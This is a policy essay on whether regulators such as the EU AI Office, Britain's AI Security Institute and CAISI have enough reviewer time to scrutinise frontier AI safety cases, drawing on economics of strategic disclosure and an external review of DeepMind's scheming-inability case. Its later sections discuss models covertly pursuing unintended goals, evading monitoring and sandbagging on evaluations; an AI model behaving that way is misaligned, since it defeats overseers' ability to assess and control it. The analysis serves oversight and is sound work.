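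Reports of new hiring are harder to reconcile. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the Office was "now expanding" by 38 people who would monitor AI companies. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had 71 people in total, and that the Commission expected to add about 40 posts to the two units during 2027. The two reports probably describe the same posts, in which case few of the new staff were at work when enforcement began in August 2026. If half of the new staff join a safety unit of 36, each filing in the illustration would get 560 hours.

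That would still be far from the more than 150 people that the researcher quoted by Dagens PS seems to have in mind. With 150 people, each filing would get 1,500 hours, a little under half the time of an Apollo-sized assessment.

### Who can evaluate a model

Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". That is encouraging for cyber risks, but a safety case may also rest on claims about biology or about a model's tendency to deceive, which a good security engineer may not be able to judge. Suppose only three of the 36 know enough biology to assess whether a model could help to make a weapon. Together they would have 1,200 hours for reviews, or 30 hours per filing, to assess the biology claims, however many colleagues could read the rest.

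Such people are hard to hire. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the Commission recruited 27 "technology specialists" for the whole Office in two rounds, and says the safety unit has attracted some top technical talent. Dagens PS attributes the slow recruitment largely to rigid EU pay scales, which compete badly with AI company salaries. The safety unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal. Its current head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of telecoms policy but none directly in AI safety. He therefore can't be counted among the evaluators, though his background is little evidence of how well he runs the unit.

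Those evaluators have other work. Transformer counts well over 100 responsibilities for the Office as a whole. In August 2026, the Office sent its first formal requests for information (on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, and on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In one set, it asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

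By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about their recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. Six people spending a month on the answers would use 800 hours, more than two filings' worth in the illustration. The questions are a good use of time and may reveal more than a model report would, but responding to a public failure leaves experts less time for filings about models that haven't failed yet.

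Even a filing that someone reads closely may go unverified. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society organisations, supported by members of the European Parliament and researchers, argue that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The organisations ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including how much computing power a developer used and its evaluation results.

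### Britain and the United States

The largest government team of model evaluators among these bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute, isn't a regulator. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it tests leading models before and after release. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. On the illustration's assumptions, its technical staff alone could spend 1,000 hours on each of 40 models. The quarter share may be too high for the Institute, because it also does its own research, or too low, because it has no enforcement work.

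The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. It was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. At $1.30 to the pound, £66 million is about $86 million, which fits the Associated Press figure better. If the staff ratio also holds for technical staff, the American centre has about 30, though that is a guess.

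Despite its size, CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, over roughly two years, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. If the whole budget had gone on evaluations, each would have cost about half a million dollars, a twentieth of the $10 million that the running example assumes for a review. The example may overestimate the cost, but it is more likely that testing a model's capabilities is a much smaller task than reviewing a safety case, because a capability test covers only part of the evidence in such a case.

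The larger institute may find more vulnerabilities. Transformer points out that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's joint system card for Mythos and Fable both list several that the British institute found and none from CAISI. This is weak evidence about detection rates because the companies chose what to publish. CAISI also does some of its testing in classified settings, so it may have reported flaws that no system card mentions.

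In June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer. Developers still know when the centre tests their own models, but they can no longer learn from published reports how often it tests rivals' models. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

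Congress may provide more money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a bill to establish the centre in law would give it $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the same hearing that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector. Increasing the budget tenfold would therefore probably buy less than ten times as many staff hours.

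Scrutiny by either institute deters a developer only if the findings reach someone who can impose a loss on the developer, such as a regulator, a customer or the public.

### California and New York

Under California's 2025 frontier AI law, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly coordinates the response to fires, floods and earthquakes. The largest developers must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, normally every three months. Seven developers would produce 28 summaries a year. One expert working full-time on these summaries could spend 57 hours on each. Spending 360 hours on each, as in the illustration, would take about six full-time experts.

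The office must review the incident reports that developers send, but the law doesn't give it the job of evaluating models. It must begin publishing anonymised annual summaries of incidents in 2027. Until then, developers have no public record from which to estimate how closely the office reads what it receives.

New York is setting up an office inside its Department of Financial Services, under a law that takes effect in January 2027. The department has long experience examining banks and insurers, which should help it check whether a company followed its own procedures, but will help much less in judging whether a test of a model's abilities was any good. The office has no completed reviews to count, so any estimate of how much scrutiny a filing will get would have to be based on the office's eventual staff and budget.

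### What scarce attention did elsewhere

No regulator has reviewed enough AI filings for anyone to measure how a shortage of review time affects the outcome. The best evidence comes from other fields, where reviewers have made thousands of similar decisions, and most of it concerns how reviewers behave rather than how companies respond.

Patents provide the clearest test of how review time affects scrutiny. Examiners at the American patent office get about 19 hours per application on average, but each promotion reduces the time an examiner gets. An examiner at the senior grade GS-14 gets roughly half the time they had at the junior grade GS-7. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed the same examiners through these promotions, so differences between strict and lenient examiners could not explain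 the result. With less time, examiners searched less for earlier inventions, made fewer of the rejections that need the most work, and granted more patents. The additional patents were of below-average quality.

This is good evidence that cutting hours lowers the detection rate, even when the reviewer has become more experienced. It doesn't show that applicants sent in worse applications as a result. The effect may also be a different size for AI. An examiner with 19 hours has close to the minimum time needed to do the job, while a reviewer with 360 hours might lose some of them without missing much. But a patent examiner has a settled legal test and a searchable record of earlier inventions. Reviewers of frontier models have neither, so they may need far more than 360 hours before extra time stops helping.

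The evidence on drugs is more disputed. A 1992 law gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deadlines for deciding on new drugs. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that approvals then bunched in the weeks before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the most serious kind of warning. However, withdrawals are rare, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the withdrawal figure runs from 1.3 to 27.8.

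FDA officials objected that the data contained errors and that the agency's own records did not support the association. Carpenter and colleagues corrected the data and stood by their conclusion, and a 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before the deadline to more safety problems. Doubtful drugs also take longer to assess and so are more likely to reach the deadline undecided, which could explain part of the pattern even if time pressure did not weaken review. The original study supports the view that time pressure weakens review, but its odds ratios can't be assumed to hold for AI.

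The default also differs. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market, whereas a model goes on sale whether or not the AI Office has finished its review. A rushed FDA reviewer may therefore approve a drug too early, while a thorough AI Office reviewer may finish after the model is on sale.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, must by law review every listed company at least once every three years. Its staff read companies' filings and send comment letters with questions about them. Many companies file their annual reports at the same time of year, which creates peaks in the staff's workload. *How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities* (Gunny and Hermis, 2020) found that busy staff scrutinised filings less, judging by their comment letters. The three-year rule therefore can't guarantee that each review is careful.

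This finding probably applies to AI better than the one on drugs, because AI releases also arrive in clusters. But AI developers have more control over timing than listed companies, which can't easily move the end of their financial year to avoid a careful reader. A developer can bring a release forward or hold it for a few weeks, so it could file when it knows that reviewers are busy. The SEC study shows why that might work, but not that companies do it.

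Only the evidence on air pollution shows people adapting to the scrutiny they are under. Many American air monitors sample the air once every six days, on a schedule that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements to show that air quality near these monitors was about 1.6 per cent worse on the days they were off. Sampling falls on a different day of the week each time, so differences between weekdays and weekends can't explain the gap. The gap was largest when a city was at high risk of breaking the federal standard, and cities issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to improve the air on those days.

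The 1.6 per cent gap is small, and it is an average over many polluters, most of whom may not have adjusted to the monitoring schedule. The study is still the most relevant of the four to the developer's decision, because it shows behaviour changing with the chance of being observed. Monitoring one day in six is also close to the review rate of 0.2 in the running example. But polluters can adapt because they know in advance which days will be monitored, whereas developers wouldn't know which filings will be reviewed if the regulator picked them at random.

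Random selection doesn't help with activities that never produce a filing. According to a New York Times report summarised by Uuk, the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which left it unclear how the Act could be enforced over the July break-in at Hugging Face. If developers respond as the cities in Zou's study did, they will take more care over public releases than over what happens inside the company beforehand. With so few developers, though, one company's decision can matter more than any average, and a study of hundreds of cities can't predict that decision.

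## Recognising when opacity serves the developer

A reviewer who cannot check a filing in the few hundred hours available needs to know why. The developer may be hiding a flaw or protecting secrets from competitors and attackers, and the filing can look much the same in either case.

A developer with a weak safety case gains from opacity because regulators are less likely to detect the weakness. The developer can make the case opaque without lying, for example by putting the one bad test result on page 340 or describing the test in words that would fit either outcome. Unlike a false statement, which leaves evidence of wrongdoing, a long and tangled document can pass for a thorough one.

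### Legitimate reasons for secrecy

A responsible developer may also write an opaque safety case. Its training methods and data may be trade secrets, which lose legal protection once they become public and which rivals could then copy easily. A full description of how a model's filters detect misuse would help people get around them. Some test results are dangerous in themselves. For example, results that show which steps of a biology procedure a model got right, and correct the ones it got wrong, could partly serve as instructions. Even harmless test questions become less useful once published, because later models may learn the answers in training.

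These reasons justify keeping particular items from the public. They are weaker reasons for withholding anything from a regulator that can store documents safely. However, a developer may doubt that a small office can do so, or fear that freedom-of-information law will force the office to release them. The reasons also don't cover a whole safety case. A developer can keep a dangerous procedure secret and still state how many tests it ran and what score would have counted as too high.

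### What an opaque filing reveals

Suppose 10 developers file safety cases, of which 7 are sound and 3 are weak. All 3 weak cases are opaque, and so are 4 of the sound ones, for reasons like those above. Of the 7 opaque cases, 3 (43 per cent) are weak, compared with 30 per cent of all cases. But a regulator that treated every opaque case as weak would be wrong about 4 of the 7.

Now suppose the regulator introduces a common format, with fixed headings and definitions, and lets developers put sensitive material in a confidential annex. Three of the four sound developers no longer have a reason to be opaque, so only one still is. The probability that an opaque filing is weak is now 3/4. The weak developers behave as they did before, but opacity has become a usable warning because most of the innocent explanations for it have gone.

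| | Sound and clear | Sound and opaque | Weak and clear | Weak and opaque | Chance that an opaque filing is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No common format | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 43% |
| Common format and annex | 6 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 75% |
| The same, but one weak developer files a clear case | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 67% |

The last row is a more realistic version of the second. Once developers know that opacity attracts attention, a weak developer may learn to fill in the format neatly. One in seven clear filings is then weak, so the regulator must keep reading the clear ones too.

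The annex also takes time to read, and a fixed format limits the developer's choice of methods. A format can't help when nobody knows how to check the evidence, for example when a model can distinguish tests from real use. The last opaque but sound developer in the example may be in that position.

### Readers who understand the sender's motives

The simplest theory predicts that only the worst developers would file opaque cases, but economists have found several conditions under which this prediction fails, even when the reader is perfectly rational and knows what the sender wants. The theory uses the same logic as the unravelling argument about silence. If readers assume that anyone who complicates a document has something to hide, every developer with a better case has a reason to be clear.

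Aghamolla and Smith built one such model, about company managers who write financial reports. *Managers' Choice of Disclosure Complexity* (Bertomeu, 2023) explains and simplifies it. The manager knows what the company is worth, cares only about the share price, and cannot lie. A report can be simple, complex in a way that expert investors can decode, or complex in a way that even experts may fail to decode. All three cost the same to write. Some managers can't choose their report's style, so investors can't conclude that every complex report is a cover-up.

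In equilibrium, managers with bad news write complex reports to obscure it, those with moderate news write simply, and those with the best news write complex reports that experts can follow. The better the news, the more strongly the manager wants the price to respond to it.

Bertomeu's simplified version has a single parameter, q, the chance that investors decode an honest complex report. Company values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A simple report reveals only that the value is above one half, and an obfuscated report reveals nothing. The solution below assumes q is 3/4.

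- Managers of companies worth less than 1/2 obfuscate.
- Those between 1/2 and 2/3 write simple reports, and investors value their companies at 7/12, the average for the group.
- Those above 2/3 write honest complex reports, a quarter of which investors fail to decode.

A manager at exactly 2/3 is indifferent between a simple report and a complex one. The simple report results in a price of 7/12. The complex report results in a price of 2/3 with probability 3/4, and in the price of an unreadable report, 1/3, with probability 1/4. Its average price is therefore also 7/12.

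Investors know that six in seven unreadable reports come from managers who obfuscate, but they can't tell which ones, so they value all the companies that file them at 1/3. The obfuscators' companies are worth only 1/4 on average, so they gain from this, while the strong companies whose honest reports nobody understood are undervalued. Weak developers could gain in the same way even if the regulator understands their motives, as long as some sound developers file safety cases that are just as hard to read.

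It is unclear whether better readers would reduce this problem. If q rises from 0.75 to 0.9 in Bertomeu's version, the share of managers who write simple reports falls from 17 to about 5 per cent, because strong companies can now rely on investors to follow a complex one. Aghamolla and Smith's original model implies the opposite, that expert investors discourage complexity. Their model can also have two self-fulfilling equilibria, one in which investors take complexity as good news and one in which they take it as bad news. A regulator that hires better reviewers therefore can't count on getting simpler safety cases.

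Share prices move by degrees, but a regulator often has to either approve or reject. In *Complicating to Persuade?*, Perez-Richet and Prady (2012) model a certifier who faces that choice. The certifier sees how complex a sender's report is, decides how much effort to put into understanding it, then approves or rejects it. Weak senders can always imitate sound ones, so both choose the same level of complexity. An opaque filing from the 10 developers would then be weak with probability 3/10, the same as any other filing.

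The level of complexity shared by the safety cases for sound and unsound products can exceed what a sound product naturally requires only if the certifier leans towards approval before it starts reading. More complexity then makes the certifier learn less but also approve on weaker evidence, and a developer with a sound product may accept the first effect to get the second. Even then, complexity does not always rise. If the certifier leans towards rejection, developers simplify their safety cases.

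In the running example, the regulator could lean towards rejection or approval, depending on how much of the harm it counts. Suppose that wrongly holding back a sound model costs $50 million and wrongly approving a weak one costs $200 million. If 7 in 10 cases are sound, the expected cost per filing is $35 million if the regulator rejects everything and $60 million if it approves everything. It therefore leans towards rejection, and developers are better served by writing clearly. If the regulator counts only $50 million of the harm because most victims live abroad, the expected cost of approving everything falls to $15 million per filing. It then leans towards approval, and developers may benefit from making their safety cases complex.

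Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco (2023), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex*, reach a similar result when the reader does not see how much the maker has complicated the product. They assume that even a careful reader can misjudge quality. If the reader would accept the product without learning anything new, the maker of a good product may complicate it so that the reader relies less on a reading that could be wrong. If the reader would reject the product without learning anything new, the maker of a bad one may simplify it in the hope that the reader mistakes it for a good one.

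If reviewers wrongly find a flaw in 10 per cent of sound cases, a careful developer in the running example expects to lose $10 million on each clear filing. Opacity could save it some of that money if deployment goes ahead whenever reviewers are unsure. Under a licensing system, the model stays off the market while reviewers are unsure, so the same developer should want them to understand everything. The default rule for unresolved cases may therefore affect how clearly developers write their safety cases as well as when they deploy.

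Asriyan and colleagues also let the sender choose the product's quality, and find that greater complexity can accompany either higher or lower quality. Higher demand makes products more complex and worse. When the sender's interests come closer to the reader's, products become more complex but better, because the reader has good reason to trust the sender and checks less strictly. Longer safety cases are therefore poor evidence that safety has declined. Stronger competition makes products better and simpler in the model, because a reader who rejects one product can look for another.

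### When competition restores disclosure

Jain and Whitmeyer (2020), in *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, examine competition more closely, with drug companies and doctors as their main example. They cite an estimate that a doctor would need 600 hours to skim one month's research relevant to general practice. In the model, two sellers each decide how much information to make available before they know how good their own products are. The buyer must choose one product, and learning takes her more effort the further her belief moves from where it started.

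A single seller would limit what a buyer can learn, but two sellers may both disclose all their information. Suppose the buyer thinks each product has an even chance of being good. If studying a product takes a certain amount of effort, her best plan is to study one until she puts its chance of being good at either 25 or 75 per cent, and then choose without studying the other. If the first seller withholds information, she can study the second product instead and choose just as well, so the first seller gains nothing by withholding it.

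Competition can restore full disclosure only if attention takes the buyer enough effort. When the odds are even, the effort of becoming certain about one product must exceed an eighth of the difference in value between a good product and a bad one. If it takes less, she reads about both products, and a seller can gain by holding something back. Whatever the effort, there is also an equilibrium in which neither seller reveals anything and the buyer doesn't look, so competition doesn't guarantee full disclosure.

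The result applies better to a government department choosing which of two models to buy than to a regulator. The department can reject an opaque supplier and read the other's documents, but a regulator may have to assess both models, and a clear safety case for one reveals little about the risks of the other.

### Readers who take a filing at face value

*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) models two advocates with opposite aims, each controlling a set of genuine results that they can withhold but not invent. An institution cannot force them to disclose these results, but it decides in advance how much prominence each side gets. The reader averages whatever evidence is on display without considering why the rest is missing.

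In one example, a result is 9 one time in five and 4 the rest of the time, so the true average is 5. One advocate shows only nines and the other only fours. If the reader sees equal numbers of each, they estimate the average at 6.5. The institution can prevent this by giving every result a fixed weight before anyone knows its value and cancelling the weight of any result an advocate withholds. Because a fifth of results are nines, the first advocate shows only a fifth of its results while the second shows four fifths. The reader sees one nine for every four fours and estimates 5. If advocates could transfer the weight of withheld results to the ones they show, the estimate would return to 6.5.

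Equal prominence gives the right answer only when there are many results and both sides draw on the same kind of evidence. But the advantage of fixed weights still matters for safety cases, because a developer normally files without an opponent. In the model, as one side's share of attention approaches zero, the reader's conclusion approaches the extreme the other side favours. A regulator could reduce this bias by letting outside evaluators submit their own results, and by making developers list their tests in advance so that it can see when a result is missing. Cao and Sun present their trusting reader as a limiting case. They cite experiments in which people are too trusting, but say that those experiments don't establish this exact behaviour.

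*Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment on how trusting people are when a disclosure is complex rather than incomplete. The experiment paired 294 people, none over 25, in a 30-round game. In each round, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully, but could present it as a single number or as a string of up to 20 numbers that added up to it. The receiver then had a minute to guess the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for higher guesses.

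Senders usually made their reports complex when the secret number was low. When it was 1 or 2, more than 72 per cent of reports had at least 15 numbers to add up. When it was 9 or 10, more than 72 per cent had 5 or fewer. On average, receivers guessed 1.2 too high when the number was 1 and 0.9 too high when it was 2. By Jin and colleagues' measure, a sender whose number was 2 could expect to earn 71 per cent more than if every receiver had worked it out.

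Most receivers knew that complex reports tended to come with low secret numbers. The secret number behind the longest reports (16 to 20 numbers) averaged 3.6. When asked about these reports at the end, receivers gave estimates that averaged 2.5, which was too low, yet their guesses during the game had averaged 4.2. Only 12.6 per cent overestimated the average when asked, and Jin and colleagues classed these people as naive about senders' motives.

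When Jin and colleagues built a statistical model of receivers' guesses, adding overconfidence improved its fit far more than adding naivety did. Of the 160 participants who also took a short arithmetic test, 33.8 per cent overestimated their scores. A receiver who hurriedly adds a long string of numbers and gets 7 should suspect an error, because senders with a 7 seldom send long strings, but an overconfident receiver trusts the sum. Participants learned the true number after every round, which reduced receivers' mistakes but did not eliminate them, while senders with low numbers learned to make their reports more complex.

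Professional reviewers know their subject and have more than a minute, so we can't assume their errors would be as large. But they may still be overconfident, since Jin and colleagues cite earlier research in which overconfidence grew with the difficulty of the task. Reviewers should therefore be less confident in a conclusion they reached by working through a dense argument than in one that was clear from the start. The experiment also gave senders no honest reason for complexity, so complexity is probably a weaker warning sign in real filings.

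### Signs to look for

It is not known how often weak AI safety cases show the following signs. Each sign has an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to ask the developer about it and examine the answer.

Claims without thresholds are the easiest to spot. If a developer writes that its model gives "limited" help to someone making a biological weapon, no test result can contradict the claim. If it had written beforehand that a score above 20 per cent would stop the release, a score of 35 per cent would clearly rule release out. Sometimes the science is not advanced enough to support a number, but a sound developer can explain that and describe a result that would have changed its mind. A threshold that first appears after the results, or rises between two versions of a filing, is worse than no threshold.

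Selective reporting of tests is harder to detect because everything in the filing may be true. Azar (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Cryptography*, points out that a sender that sees the results first can suppress the bad ones even if every result it discloses is verifiably correct. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2 per cent of attempts, and the developer runs five batches of 50 attempts. There is a 90 per cent chance that at least one batch contains no successes, and the developer can report only that batch. A reviewer should notice when a test from the last filing has disappeared, or when the results come from an earlier version of the model. Developers sometimes retire tests for good reasons, such as when every new model gets full marks.

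A filing with no negative results should also raise doubts. If a developer runs 40 independent tests on a safe model and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of no alarms is only 13 per cent. Real tests overlap, which makes a clean record somewhat more likely. Even so, serious testing normally turns up a safeguard that failed at first or an expert who disagreed. A developer that fixed such problems has little reason to leave them out.

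Undefined terms let a developer make a claim that readers will interpret in different ways. For example, a safety case that only repeats the phrase "sufficiently minimize" from OpenAI's framework has not shown that the safeguards do so. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021), a laboratory experiment on voluntary disclosure, found that senders profited from vague messages by fooling the less sophisticated receivers. Requiring precision made the messages easier to interpret, but fewer senders disclosed anything. A regulator that insists on definitions must therefore also prevent developers from dropping the claim instead.

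The last sign is evidence that the developer cites but doesn't supply, as when a filing rests on "extensive internal testing" but includes no report of it. The report may contain trade secrets or dangerous details, but the developer can submit those in a confidential annex. If the regulator can store the report safely and the developer still refuses to send it, keeping secrets from rivals no longer explains the refusal. A developer that sends the report within days of being asked probably had it when it filed, while one that needs two months may still be writing it.

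## Reviewing a safety case in limited time

Asking a developer for a missing report helps only if the safety argument depends on it, and a reviewer with a few hundred hours has to find out quickly whether it does. The procedure below has seven steps: specify the decision and the exact claim, map the argument, find the few steps in the argument that the conclusion depends on, look for reasons each could fail, check a sample of the evidence, ask what is missing, and record confidence and decide. Most of the procedure comes from an outside review of a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025.

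### The review of DeepMind's safety case

DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people with backgrounds in safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance examined that argument. Each worked about one day a week for three months. Together they spent four person-months, or roughly 530 hours based on the working year used earlier.

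The review team read the published paper, DeepMind's safety framework and the model's short public description. They saw no internal documents and did not run the model. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

The reviewers found important gaps in the safety case, although they thought it was unusually explicit for the field. Their review shows that outsiders can raise serious concerns from public documents alone. We can't estimate a detection rate from it, because it covers only one case and nobody knows how many flaws that case has. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, also helped to create Assurance 2.0, the method they used, so the reviewers' good opinion of the method is not independent.

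A regulator with 360 hours per filing has about two thirds of this team's time. That may be enough for experienced reviewers, because the structured analysis took only six weeks and some members spent part of the remaining time learning how safety cases work. Members had already noticed many of the concerns when they first read the paper alone, and the most experienced members found them most easily.

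One way to divide 360 hours appears below, next to a division of the 120 hours that remain when ten developers file in the same month. Both divisions are untested judgements.

| Step | 360 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the decision and the claim | 20 | 15 |
| Map the argument | 40 | 15 |
| Find the steps that matter | 20 | 10 |
| Search for reasons they could fail | 100 | 30 |
| Check a sample of the evidence | 100 | 25 |
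| Ask what is missing | 40 | 10 |
| Record confidence and decide | 40 | 15 |

When there is less time for a review, the first step should be shortened least, because a reviewer who misreads the claim wastes the remaining time. Mapping is shortened a lot, since 40 hours is enough for three people to read a 120-page filing, but 15 hours is enough for only one.

### Fixing the decision and the claim

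The six reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used its safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it as research. They also found the safety case's claim unclear. DeepMind's diagram of the argument refers to an unnamed model in an unnamed deployment and covers every kind of severe harm, while the text mostly discusses harm through scheming. "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android and Search. The safety case does not define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

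A usable claim fits into one sentence and includes the model version, the tools the model can use, its users, the harm, the acceptable probability and an expiry date. The expiry date matters because reviews are slow. DeepMind limited its case to Gemini 2.5 Pro and immediate successors within four months, but the outside review appeared almost a year after the case.

A reviewer who is short of time should not try to reconstruct a vague claim. The team reviewing DeepMind's safety case researched a definition of harm and drew up an eleven-part model of the system because it had no regular contact with the company. With such contact, the team writes, it could have rejected the case on its earliest findings and asked for the missing material before doing more work.

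Asking the developer to clarify an unclear claim causes delay. If the default rule lets deployment go ahead without an answer, the developer has little reason to reply quickly. In that case, the reviewer should assess the broadest reading of the claim and tell the developer that they are doing so.

### Mapping the argument and finding the steps that matter

The reviewer then draws the argument as a tree, with the claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. DeepMind's tree has two branches. The first is the claim that a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how people monitor it) to cause severe harm. The second is the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, and the evidence is its poor performance on tests of them.

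Drawing a safety case's argument as a diagram shows where links between evidence and claims are missing. In several places, DeepMind attached test results directly to a claim without explaining why the results support it. Feakins and colleagues criticise the same fault in a published template for cyber safety cases, which gives evidence that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack but no argument connecting that evidence to the claim.

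A reviewer with limited time can drop the formal notation first. The team checked DeepMind's diagram against the rules of a standard notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, but a one-page sketch is enough to follow the logic. The rules do require an author to write down the assumption behind each step, so a reviewer who works from a sketch may overlook an assumption.

The reviewer finds the steps that matter by assuming each in turn is false and checking whether the conclusion still holds. If the stealth tests were worthless, DeepMind could still rely on the tests of situational awareness, because a model is supposed to need both abilities to do severe harm. But if a model can do severe harm with neither ability, the conclusion fails no matter how well DeepMind ran its tests. The claim that both are necessary therefore deserves the most time. An essential part of that claim is that ordinary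 oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm, and DeepMind supported this with one short paragraph.

When either of two branches is enough to support a safety case, a reviewer with little time can examine just one, but this is risky if the branches share a weakness. Both sets of DeepMind's tests measure behaviour, so a model that recognised them could have failed both on purpose (sandbagging). DeepMind acknowledged this but gave no evidence against it. Before skipping a branch, the reviewer should at least ask what could make both branches wrong.

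### Looking for reasons a step could fail

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt part of an argument a defeater. Developers are badly placed to find defeaters in their own cases because they want the argument to succeed. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) propose that challengers look for them, first inside the team, then elsewhere in the company, then outside it, with the developer revising the case after each round. They compare this to a trial, in which the prosecution's bias offsets the defence's. They cite, for example, an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch.

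The DeepMind reviewers likewise set out to show that the system was unsafe. They challenged the idea that ordinary oversight is enough by looking for people who had caused severe harm without any stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

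Both were accidents, and Knight's loss was below the team's $1 billion threshold, so neither shows that a saboteur would succeed. CrowdStrike is still a good counterexample to the premise as DeepMind worded it. A saboteur with the same access could presumably have made the same change and called it a mistake.

A reviewer who tries to break a safety case will always find a possible flaw. The team listed 20 defeaters, half of which DeepMind had already noted in its own paper. Under Assurance 2.0, the conclusion is unsupported until the developer has refuted each defeater or assessed and accepted the remaining risk. A regulator that failed every case with an open defeater would fail careful developers too, which raises e, the rate of false accusations. It would also give developers a reason to stop listing their doubts. The reviewer therefore has to distinguish defeaters that would overturn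 the conclusion from those that would only narrow it.

The team worked out several routes to severe harm, including one in which an employee gives a model far more access than its task requires, so the model could cause harm without stealth or awareness. A reviewer short of time can skip most of these routes first, because one credible route is enough to refute a claim that none exists. But without the rest, the reviewer has a poorer idea of how bad the harm could be, and so how strong the evidence should be.

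### Checking a sample of the evidence

For each piece of evidence, the reviewer asks whether the result would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. DeepMind ran 11 tests of situational awareness, but nine of them depend on whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish a task, so the team counted about three distinct tests. A model could also fail them because it is bad at using tools rather than because it lacks situational awareness.

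The team found only two of the five stealth tests informative. In another test, models swayed people's decisions between 35 and 56 per cent of the time without detection. This result, from DeepMind's own paper, counts somewhat against its claim. Overall, the team found moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably do these particular tasks, and only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities in real use.

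A large filing has too much evidence to check in full. Suppose it cites 40 test results, 4 of which are defective. A random sample of 10 has a 70 per cent chance of including at least one of the 4, and a sample of 5 has a 43 per cent chance. If only one result is defective, the chances fall to 25 and 12.5 per cent. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable way to detect general carelessness, but it will probably miss a single bad result. The reviewer should check all the evidence supporting the two or three steps of the argument that matter, and spend any remaining time on a few other results that the developer couldn't have predicted would be checked.

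Reviewers with limited time can most easily skip scoring the strength of evidence numerically. Two members of the team used a formal method to weigh the tests and valued the exercise, but found its outputs of little direct use. Reviewers can next skip repeating the tests, but they then lose an important check. The DeepMind reviewers could judge from the published descriptions whether a test was relevant, but not whether DeepMind had run it properly or reported the right result.

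### Asking what is missing

In older industries, a safety case comes with a log of hazards, a target for each risk, and an estimate of how much risk remains after safeguards. DeepMind's paper came with none of these, and the reviewers did not know whether any existed.

They recommend that developers supply such documents, along with the full design of each test, the reasons for its pass mark, any precautions against sandbagging, and the changes that would invalidate the case. Developers should also name the weakest parts of their own argument, but reviewers should guess these first so that the developer's answer doesn't influence them. If evidence is too sensitive to publish, developers should state in the public version that it exists and how it supports the argument, and give trusted reviewers controlled access to it.

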